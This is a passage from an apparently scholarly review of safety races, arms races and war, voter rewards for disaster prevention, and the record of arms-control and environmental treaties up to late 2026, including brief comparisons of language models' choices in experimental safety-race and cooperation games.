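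The experiment set *r* at 10%, 60% or 90%. At 10%, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the race is a deadlock. At 60% and 90%, two safe players do better, and both could stay safe if each expected the other to.

Players can also react to each other, which changes the prediction. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can be unsafe once, then copy the rival and win by half a step with very little risk, so always playing safe is not stable when such strategies are available. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: two that ignore the rival's moves, and two that open with a fixed move and then copy the rival's last one. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy.

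*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting predictions for a population in which successful strategies spread. Unsafe choices should make up 99% of choices when *r* is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. The 338 people in Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis chose unsafe development 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those levels, which is less often than predicted at the two lower levels and far more often at the highest.

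Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of players' appetite for gambling did not predict their choices in the race either. The somewhat higher figure at 10% is weak evidence that the level of risk matters, because the researchers added that version later and recruited a different mix of players. About two-thirds were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter at 60%.

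The rival's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This resembles the copying often found in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. It also fits the idea that when one competitor abandons safety, others can follow. However, the figure does not measure cause and effect, because players' earlier choices influence both the rival's last move and their own next one.

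The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those in front, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In their fullest analysis, the pattern is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when both players were safe in the previous round, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate has the opposite sign.

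The result also has a simpler explanation than fear of falling behind. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can take the higher payoff from unsafe development without risking one. The direction of the result agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, where weaker teams cut corners on safety, but the experiment can't test that model's central concern, a disaster that harms everyone.

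### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

A model could match the human average and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, but no single feature of the race predicted its choices well, whereas the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two, both of which began with safe moves by each side. A simulation that used copies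 of one model in place of people would therefore miss much of the variety that makes a human rival hard to predict.

A language model may also give a sensible-looking answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In a further test, changing which letter stood for the safe option altered how the model responded to different stories about the same game. These results come from one small model and do not show how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the race.

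*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 dangerous situations built on simple games. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61% of the time. They did so in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and only modestly more often, 57%, in stag hunts, where self-interest doesn't conflict with mutual restraint. Changing the rules, especially by adding a mediator, raised the rate of good outcomes by up to 31%. The models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

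### From players to governments

Abbink noted in an early survey of conflict experiments that a laboratory lets researchers change one factor while holding the rest constant, but that its artificial setting may make the results a poor guide to conflict elsewhere. Students in the rocket experiment took home about A$31.50 on average, so they had far less at stake than a government that may lose a war if it misjudges a rival.

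Higher stakes may encourage a first strike when the attacker escapes harm, but discourage it when both sides would suffer. Players in the button game attacked more often when they could lose more from an attack, which suggests that experiments with small stakes understate the effect of fear. But larger arsenals can also make war worse for everyone, and in the repeated arming experiment in *The Costs of Conflict*, cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage from conflict grew with the players' arms.

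The games are also short. A player in the button game had at most a minute and met the other person once, and the rocket game ended after 13 rounds. Governments have years to build trust, but in that time a rival can also change leaders or develop a new weapon. Players in the rocket game could not sign a treaty, call in an inspector or look for allies, so the high rate of strikes shows the effect of fear without the institutions that states use to contain it.

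Individuals may be poor substitutes for governments and companies, which decide in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) used a theory of how individuals respond to fear to predict that people would attack groups more often than individuals, because they find groups more frightening. Instead, attacks were most common when three people deciding together faced one person.

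Officials also decide on behalf of people who can dismiss them, whereas the players in Milinski's groups were protecting their own money. The players could see each round how much the fund had raised, and they kept their savings if it reached the target. Such experiments therefore do not test the argument that leaders neglect prevention because voters give them little credit for it.

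## Statistical studies of arms races, war and prevention spending

Historical records can show how often real arms races end in war, which experiments can't. The first count to attract wide attention was *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), which covered 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending and calculated how fast it was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two growth rates, so that the result would be high only if both sides had been increasing their spending quickly at the same time.

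Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might well help to cause it. He applied the finding to the US debate at the time over SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

However, a build-up by one state could count as a race under this measure, because growth of 30% on one side and 3% on the other gives the same product as growth of about 9.5% on both. Wallace also split the two world wars, which supplied most of his evidence, into pairs of opponents. With this method, if three powers that have been arming fight two others that have done the same, one war is recorded as six races and six wars. He even counted the Soviet Union's clash with Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

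Diehl (1983) criticised Wallace's coding in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* and repeated the test with a different measure of arms races, on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. The link between arms races and war almost disappeared. Sample (1997) then combined the rival measures and lists of disputes in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* to find which choices had caused the disagreement. The table includes one of her comparisons, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

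| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's data include only 13 races, which weakens the result as evidence against a link between arms races and war. One war fewer would have cut the rate of war from 23% to 15%, and the study could easily have missed a true difference as large as the one Sample found. Sample found a positive and statistically significant link whichever measure or list she used, and leaving out the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference.

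If arms races and wars were unrelated, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed a race in her comparison would have become wars, but 14 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 10,000, although this calculation assumes the disputes are independent, and disputes between the same states often are not. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states show a similar pattern. War followed 21% of the confrontations that came after a build-up by both sides and 8% of the rest.

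After the corrections, a dispute that follows an arms race is roughly three times as likely to become a war as one that does not. But about three-quarters of the disputes that follow a race still end without war, and 17 of the 31 wars in Sample's comparison had no race before them. Even if arms races caused the whole difference in risk, they would account for only about 10 of the 31 wars.

### Races that deter and rivals that would have fought anyway

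All three studies looked only at disputes, so they could have missed a benefit of arming if it kept disputes from starting. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of states that race and 100 that do not, fear of war might keep 90 of the racing pairs out of any dispute. If three of the other ten go to war, 30% of the racing pairs' disputes end in war. If 50 of the non-racing pairs have a dispute and five of them go to war, the rate is only 10%. A scholar who looked only at disputes would conclude that racing tripled the risk of war, although the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

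Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders saw each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Races made both disputes and wars more likely, so the danger found in earlier studies was not just a result of leaving out races that ended peacefully.

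It is harder to rule out that something else, such as rivalry, causes both arms races and war. In a hypothetical example, 100 disputes are between rivals, and 40 of these follow an arms race. Another 400 are between other states, and 20 of these follow one. A quarter of the rivals' disputes and 5% of the others become wars, whether or not there was a race. War then follows 18% of the disputes with a race and 8% of those without one, even though races have no effect, because most of the races are between rivals. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious in this way.

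Rider, Findley and Diehl examined rivalry in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011). In a review of this line of research, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou conclude that arms races are a secondary but still important cause of wars between rivals. Gibler and colleagues had earlier tried to control for hostility between states by modelling the start of a dispute and its escalation to war separately, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But some rivals are far more hostile than others, and a model can control only for the differences recorded in the data.

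Research on the origins of arms races makes it more plausible that races and wars have a common cause. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, found that races were most likely between states that dispute territory and in the early years of a new leader. Both conditions could also lead to war without an arms race.

According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, Sample's later work found that arms races between major powers were associated with war only before 1945, and that the association before then did not depend on rivalry. Nuclear weapons may have ended the association. But the major powers have fought so few wars with each other since 1945 that the later data could hardly show an association even if there were one.

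### What a count of build-ups leaves out

Huntington's definition of an arms race includes states' reasons for arming, which budgets do not show. Many researchers therefore speak of "mutual military build-ups", which may happen by coincidence, such as when two countries replace old equipment in the same years. Nioutsikos and colleagues think this has brought the statistical debate to a stalemate, and that only historical research can show which build-ups were races.

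Nioutsikos and colleagues give an example from before the First World War. After Greece defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government bought two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the head of the general staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships were ready. The First World War then broke out, and Britain took both ships for its own fleet. They believe that nothing else prevented a Greek attack, though this is hard to know.

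A dataset would record this race, if at all, as a build-up without a war, which would count as evidence that races are harmless. Some researchers found no mutual build-up between Greece and its Ottoman or Turkish neighbour at any time, even though the two fought four wars. The case is also good evidence that a race can cause war through a commitment problem, which arises when a state's rival is about to grow stronger. Greece was in this position because an arms purchase would have shifted the balance towards its rival.

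### Higher spending and later conflict

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) asked whether a country that spends more on its armed forces is later more or less likely to be in a conflict. They used data on 161 countries over 75 years and counted any armed conflict that involved a government and killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. They compared each country with itself over time, which removed the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a permanently hostile neighbour. They also allowed for worldwide trends and for whether the country was already in conflict.

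Higher spending had no clear effect on the chance of conflict over the first two or three years. A 12% increase, a typical year-to-year change, was associated with a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later. Since countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, that is a fall of only about half a percentage point. The chance of conflict fell by 3.6% in democracies but rose by 0.8% in autocracies. The same increase was also associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year, although the country that had spent more lost fewer of its own people.

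Benmelech and Monteiro think these figures understate deterrence, because governments that expect a war spend more beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. This is reasonable, but other influences could make spending look more protective than it is. For example, a country that grows richer can afford a larger army and may also become less prone to civil war, even if the army deters nobody.

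Most of the conflicts were civil wars, and the fall was concentrated in them. For wars between states, the country-level data showed no effect. Benmelech and Monteiro then looked at pairs of countries and combined their spending, which comes closer to measuring an arms race. Joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. They found a fall only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one state helping the other's enemies, and this part of the study rests on just 61 conflicts. It gives little support to the view that joint build-ups quickly lead to war, and not much more to the idea that they keep the peace.

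### Whether states react to each other's spending

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It had risen for eleven years in a row and was 41% higher than in 2016 after adjusting for inflation. American spending fell by 7.5% to $954 billion, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. Chinese spending rose by 7.4% to an estimated $336 billion, and European spending rose by 14% to $864 billion.

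Some of this growth looks like competition. SIPRI links Japan's build-up to concern about China and North Korea, and much of Morocco's and Algeria's spending to tension between them. But Ukraine spent 40% of its output on its armed forces because it was already at war. The world total therefore can't show how much military spending is a reaction to other countries' spending.

Economists try to measure arms races with reaction functions, which estimate how much one country's military spending changes when other countries' spending changes. Yesilyurt and Elhorst (2017), in *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, studied 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. They measured military spending as a share of national output and compared 32 combinations of a statistical model and a definition of "neighbour". In their preferred version, neighbours were countries that shared a land or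 sea border, except that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could react to any country.

When its neighbours' average military spending, as a share of output, rose by 10%, a country's own share rose by about 2.4% in the same year. Each year's share depends heavily on the last, so the effect of a lasting increase builds up to about 5%. For example, if a country and all its neighbours spent 2% of output and the neighbours then moved to 2.2%, the country would move to about 2.05% at once and to 2.1% in the end. If two neighbours both reacted this strongly, each response would be half the size of the one before, so the build-up would level off, as in the stable case of Richardson's equations.

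Neighbouring countries may raise their military budgets together because they face the same threat, so a country that reacts to its neighbours' spending is not necessarily reacting to enemies. German military spending rose by 24% in 2025 and Polish spending by 23%, but the two countries are allies and neither is arming against the other.

*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) examined military spending in 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. Countries spent more when others that mattered to their security did, a group that included friendly neighbours and regional powers. Spending by hostile countries alone had only a small effect, which was not statistically significant. A theory of arms races would lead one to expect hostile countries' spending to have the larger effect.

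Studies of particular pairs of countries have had little more success in finding arms races. Dunne and colleagues report that even the evidence for a Cold War race between the superpowers depends on how researchers set up their equations. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which several studies agree that there was a race, but an analysis based on how hostile the two were to each other found no evidence of one. Many studies of Greece and Turkey have produced no clear result.

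These findings are evidence against a simple rule that every state matches its rival's budget. They are weaker evidence on whether rivals compete. An average over 136 countries can hide strong reactions in a few pairs, and a government may answer a new fleet with mines or missiles that cost far less. It may also respond to what it expects its rival to buy, in which case its spending will rise before its rival's.

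Poor data may also hide some reactions. SIPRI's growth rate implies that the world spent about $2 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, far less than the CIA's figure of $2.7 trillion. Random errors in the figures for a rival's spending make a country's response to it look weaker than it is. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) combines many sources into a new Global Military Spending Dataset, which estimates missing values and shows how uncertain each figure is. When the researchers used it to repeat an earlier study, the estimated effect of economic growth on military spending was five times as large, and the reduction associated with having a democratic ally was three times as large. These results don't concern rivals, but they show that old estimates can be far too small.

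*Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) records when every state adopted each of 31 military technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Researchers can use it to test whether states copy a rival's new weapons even when their total spending stays the same, a kind of arms race that budget data would miss.

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

In the models of accountability described earlier, voters as well as rivals are a reason governments spend too little on prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward this spending. They matched US federal spending on natural disasters in each county with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, so that they could compare how the vote for the president's party changed after spending on relief and after spending on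 preparedness.

Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. On that estimate, a president who moved $10 million from relief to preparedness would spare the country about $150 million in damage but lose votes.

The $15 is an average for past projects, and the next project may save less if governments have already protected the places most at risk. The average is also hard to estimate, because counties that receive preparedness money may differ from others in how carefully they plan. But preparedness would still be a good investment even if the return were much lower than $15.

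It is harder to tell why voters do not reward prevention spending. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in their title, but voters who cared about the future would behave in the same way if they did not know that the work had been done, or that Washington had paid for it. The suspicious voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would too, because they cannot tell a useful flood barrier from a wasteful one. Voters have much less room for doubt about a relief cheque. The county results therefore support the prediction that leaders gain little from prevention, but do not show which explanation is right.

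Later research confirms that relief wins votes. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), studied the German government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002, a month before a national election. The response raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share in the flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and about a quarter of that gain remained at the next election in 2005.

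Other work suggests that voters are more discerning. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves examined American elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but they reacted much more strongly to how the officials responded. When a president turned down a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Voters who can assign blame this accurately might also reward preparedness if it were as visible as a refusal of aid.

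*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* also reports public support for prevention. But survey respondents are told what a candidate has done or promises to do, while voters in a real election have to find this out for themselves, and prevention competes for their attention with taxes, jobs and everything else a government does. The survey and election evidence are consistent if voters value preparedness but rarely notice it.

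### Pandemic preparedness beside military budgets

In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparing for pandemics, and that international funding would have to rise by at least $10.5 billion a year to reach that level. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank that year to help close the gap. By the end of 2024 it had awarded $885 million in grants, less than a tenth of one year's shortfall, although money also reaches countries in other ways.

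The full $31 billion is about 1% of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2025. Governments could clearly afford it, but that does not show it is the right amount to spend on preparedness. The two organisations that made the estimate would also help to run the programmes, which gives them a reason to estimate high. Armed forces also serve other purposes, and a government that believes its army prevents a war will count that spending as prevention.

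A better test is how much harm the money would prevent. If a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, spending $31 billion a year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 0.31 percentage points. Severe pandemics are too rare for anyone to measure a change that small directly, so estimates of the benefit depend on judgement about what laboratories, surveillance and vaccine factories would achieve.

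The comparison also cannot show that military rivalry causes governments to underfund preparedness. Governments without a serious rival neglect it as well, and a government that spent less on weapons might use the savings for pensions or tax cuts. To find out whether military spending crowds out prevention, researchers would have to follow the same countries over time and see whether their preparedness budgets shrink when a rival's military budget grows.

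## The record of treaties

Military budgets reveal little about whether agreements restrain anyone. Treaties are more direct evidence because the parties wrote down what they would give up, and others can check whether they did. Interpreting each treaty requires knowing which strategic game the parties were playing, whether they could see each other's compliance, what a party lost by leaving, and whether it would have done the same without a treaty. The last is the hardest to establish because it can't be observed.

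### Battleships

With its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany began building a battle fleet that its naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, hoped would be too large for Britain to risk fighting. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every older battleship. Because most of Britain's own battleships were now outclassed too, Germany had a chance to compete almost from scratch. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced and might have 17 such ships by 1912. Britain ordered eight in one year, but Germany turned out to have only nine in the spring of 1912.

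Britain and Germany tried several times to agree on naval limits. Germany refused to discuss them at the Hague peace conference of 1907. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the Germans wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral if Germany went to war on the Continent. Britain offered only to take no part in an unprovoked attack on Germany, because neutrality would have left France without British help. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed in 1912 and again in 1913 that both countries stop building battleships for a year, but Germany declined.

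Better information might have prevented the panic of 1909, but not the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany was building ships partly to reduce Britain's lead, which a pause would have preserved, and partly to win political concessions. The race slowed without a treaty, because Germany could not match British spending and from 1912 gave priority to its army. In early 1913 Tirpitz told a committee of the German parliament that he could accept a British lead of 16 to 10, the ratio Churchill had announced a year earlier. If the two countries had signed a treaty then, it would look like a success today, although it would only have recorded what both were already doing.

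After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. About a third of Japanese government spending in 1921 went to the navy. That November the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished or under construction, if the others made similar cuts. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

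Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew how far it would give way. In return for Japan's concession, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims of arms agreements: reducing arms, making attack harder and gaining an advantage over a rival. The Washington treaty served all three. The parties scrapped ships, the limits on bases made it harder for either side to attack across the Pacific, and the ratio gave the British and Americans a lasting lead over Japan.

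Coe and Vaynman argued that the Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because each party could see the others' battleships in their shipyards. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons, but tonnage was harder to judge from outside, and Japan later built several cruisers well over the limit. The treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, so navies that had stopped building battleships began building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 limited them for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

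Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The only penalty for leaving was that the other signatories could build too. That penalty was small at first but became severe after the US Congress voted in 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by 70%. Japan's leaders could see that their position would worsen once those ships were ready, a commitment problem of the kind Powell described, and this was one of their reasons for attacking in December 1941.

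Tight budgets would probably have stopped some of the battleships of 1921 anyway, since Congress was already reluctant to pay for them. But a legislature finds it easier to stop when it knows that rival countries are stopping too, and restraint in battleships lasted 14 years, through the prosperous 1920s as well as the Depression. It ended because Japan came to prefer a race to the agreed ratio, which inspectors could not have prevented.

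### Missiles and missile defences

The superpowers signed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they lowered the limit to one site each. An interim agreement from the same talks, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

Missile defences can threaten a rival, although defensive weapons usually reassure one. A state that could shoot down the other side's retaliatory missiles could attack without fear, so each side had reason to answer new interceptors with more missiles. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, small-scale cheating would have gained little, because a few dozen extra interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads. Defending a whole country required large radars, which took years to build and were visible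 to satellites. Each side therefore had good reason to comply as long as the other did, which made the game closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to demolish the radar.

The United States might have given up its missile defences without a treaty. The programme survived a tied vote in the Senate in 1969, and in 1975 Congress decided to close the only American site almost as soon as it was ready.

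After SALT I, competition again moved to what the agreement did not limit. It limited launchers, and both sides put more warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the largest Soviet type carried up to ten. Satellite photographs showed silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The United States was also ahead in this technology in 1972 and had little wish to give it up, so the difficulty of counting warheads was only part of the reason the agreement did not limit them.

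Counting warheads required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union admitted under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range forces. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. Both governments would probably have made large cuts anyway, because the Cold War was ending and Russia could not have afforded to keep the whole Soviet arsenal. Inspections let each government make these cuts without having to guess what the other was hiding.

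Cuts made without inspection show why inspection matters. In 1991 and 1992, American, Soviet and Russian leaders promised to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that the United States kept its promise and Russia did not. He is probably wrong that Russia destroyed none of these weapons, since most outside estimates put its stock at one or two thousand, far below the Soviet total in 1991. But without inspection records, neither government can prove its case, and the dispute has made every later negotiation harder.

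The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal. The immediate consequences seemed minor. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force. A more serious consequence appeared in 2018, when Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as answers to American missile defences. DiNanno now lists both weapons among the threats that later limits failed to cover.

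### The end of New START

The last of these treaties, New START, dated from 2010. *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post, reports that it limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In the treaty's last years, each side therefore relied mostly on its own intelligence to judge what the other was doing.

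New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides informally keep to its main limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Donald Trump called this a good idea, but that his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

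Conditional restraint of this kind can work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each side can see the other cheat. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that Putin's offer kept the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or its checks. An American submarine could return to sea with more warheads on its missiles without Russia knowing. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if Washington ignored the offer and began to add warheads, Russia might be able to add them faster.

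The governments disagree about who is to blame. DiNanno said the treaty had become one-sided because it covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons, but only a fraction of Russia's and none of China's. He said China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its own arsenal, and stressed that the treaty could not legally be extended again. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States. In an interview reported in Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), he said it had ignored Russian proposals and claimed the freedom to act from a position of strength. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also called the United States the culprit and urged it to accept the Russian offer.

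Some American critics agree. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, accuses Trump of letting the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a successor.

DiNanno's legal point is correct but does not answer the criticism, because Putin's offer did not require an extension. The Russian account leaves out that Moscow had suspended its participation three years earlier, so accepting the offer would have meant trusting numbers that American inspectors could not check. The American position also shifted. In January Trump told the *New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without China. On 4 February his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that true arms control was impossible unless it included China (quoted in Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires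 A More Coherent Approach*).

DiNanno's speech also resembles Dulles's 1955 memo. DiNanno said the United States would "negotiate from a position of strength" and would reject any agreement that fell short of its standards. The United States may be holding out for better terms, as Fearon thought Dulles was, or it may prefer a build-up to any treaty it can expect to get. A government would probably use the same words in public in both cases. By October 2026, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026).

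### China's reasons and the Shenzhen declaration

China's main argument against joining disarmament talks is that it has far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia. It has an estimated 620, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). On 16 October 2026 Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that the three forces were not remotely comparable and that countries with huge arsenals had a special duty to disarm first. She said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join the talks at this stage, as Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026) reported.

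The American reply is that China is closing the gap with the United States and Russia. *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be about a fifth of what the United States or Russia has now, but China began its build-up while a treaty limited their arsenals and not its own.

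Both arguments have some force, and together they make a three-sided treaty very hard to design. An equal limit high enough for Washington and Moscow would let China build up to several times as many weapons as it has now. Limits in proportion to present stocks would lock in China's inferiority, as the 1922 ratio did Japan's. If the United States also decided that it needed as many weapons as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on equality with the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none.

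Inspection may be another obstacle. A country with 620 warheads has more to lose than one with 5,000 if a rival learns where its warheads are, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security should affect China most. China also uses arms talks as leverage on other issues. It held nuclear arms talks with American officials in November 2023, then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng 2026) argues that China's best bargaining chip is its willingness to attend talks at all.

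On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders set no timetable and announced no talks on limits. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

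The declaration is weaker than one from January 2022, in which the same three countries, with Britain and France, used the same sentence about nuclear war and also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Those five have discussed nuclear matters regularly since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions. No party gave up anything at Shenzhen, so there is nothing to verify and a party would lose nothing by leaving.

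The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. This may have been a sign of movement, but that morning Trump had told Fox News that China offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he described the offer accurately, China had kept the demand and put a number on it. That would still be some progress, because governments can bargain over a number more easily than over a principle.

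### Ozone and climate

Treaties about shared harms raise a different problem, because a state that stays out still benefits from what the members do. The table compares the best-known success, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, with two climate agreements.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to cut** | Every member, with ten extra years for poorer countries | Industrialised countries only | Each country sets its own target |
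| **Penalty for staying out** | Members may not trade in the listed chemicals with non-members | None | None |
| **Help for poorer countries** | From 1990, a fund that pays their added costs | Payments for projects that reduce emissions | General promises of climate finance |
| **Substitutes at the time** | Close to market for many uses | Mostly expensive | Solar and wind power becoming cheap |

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came into force once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into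 a ban.

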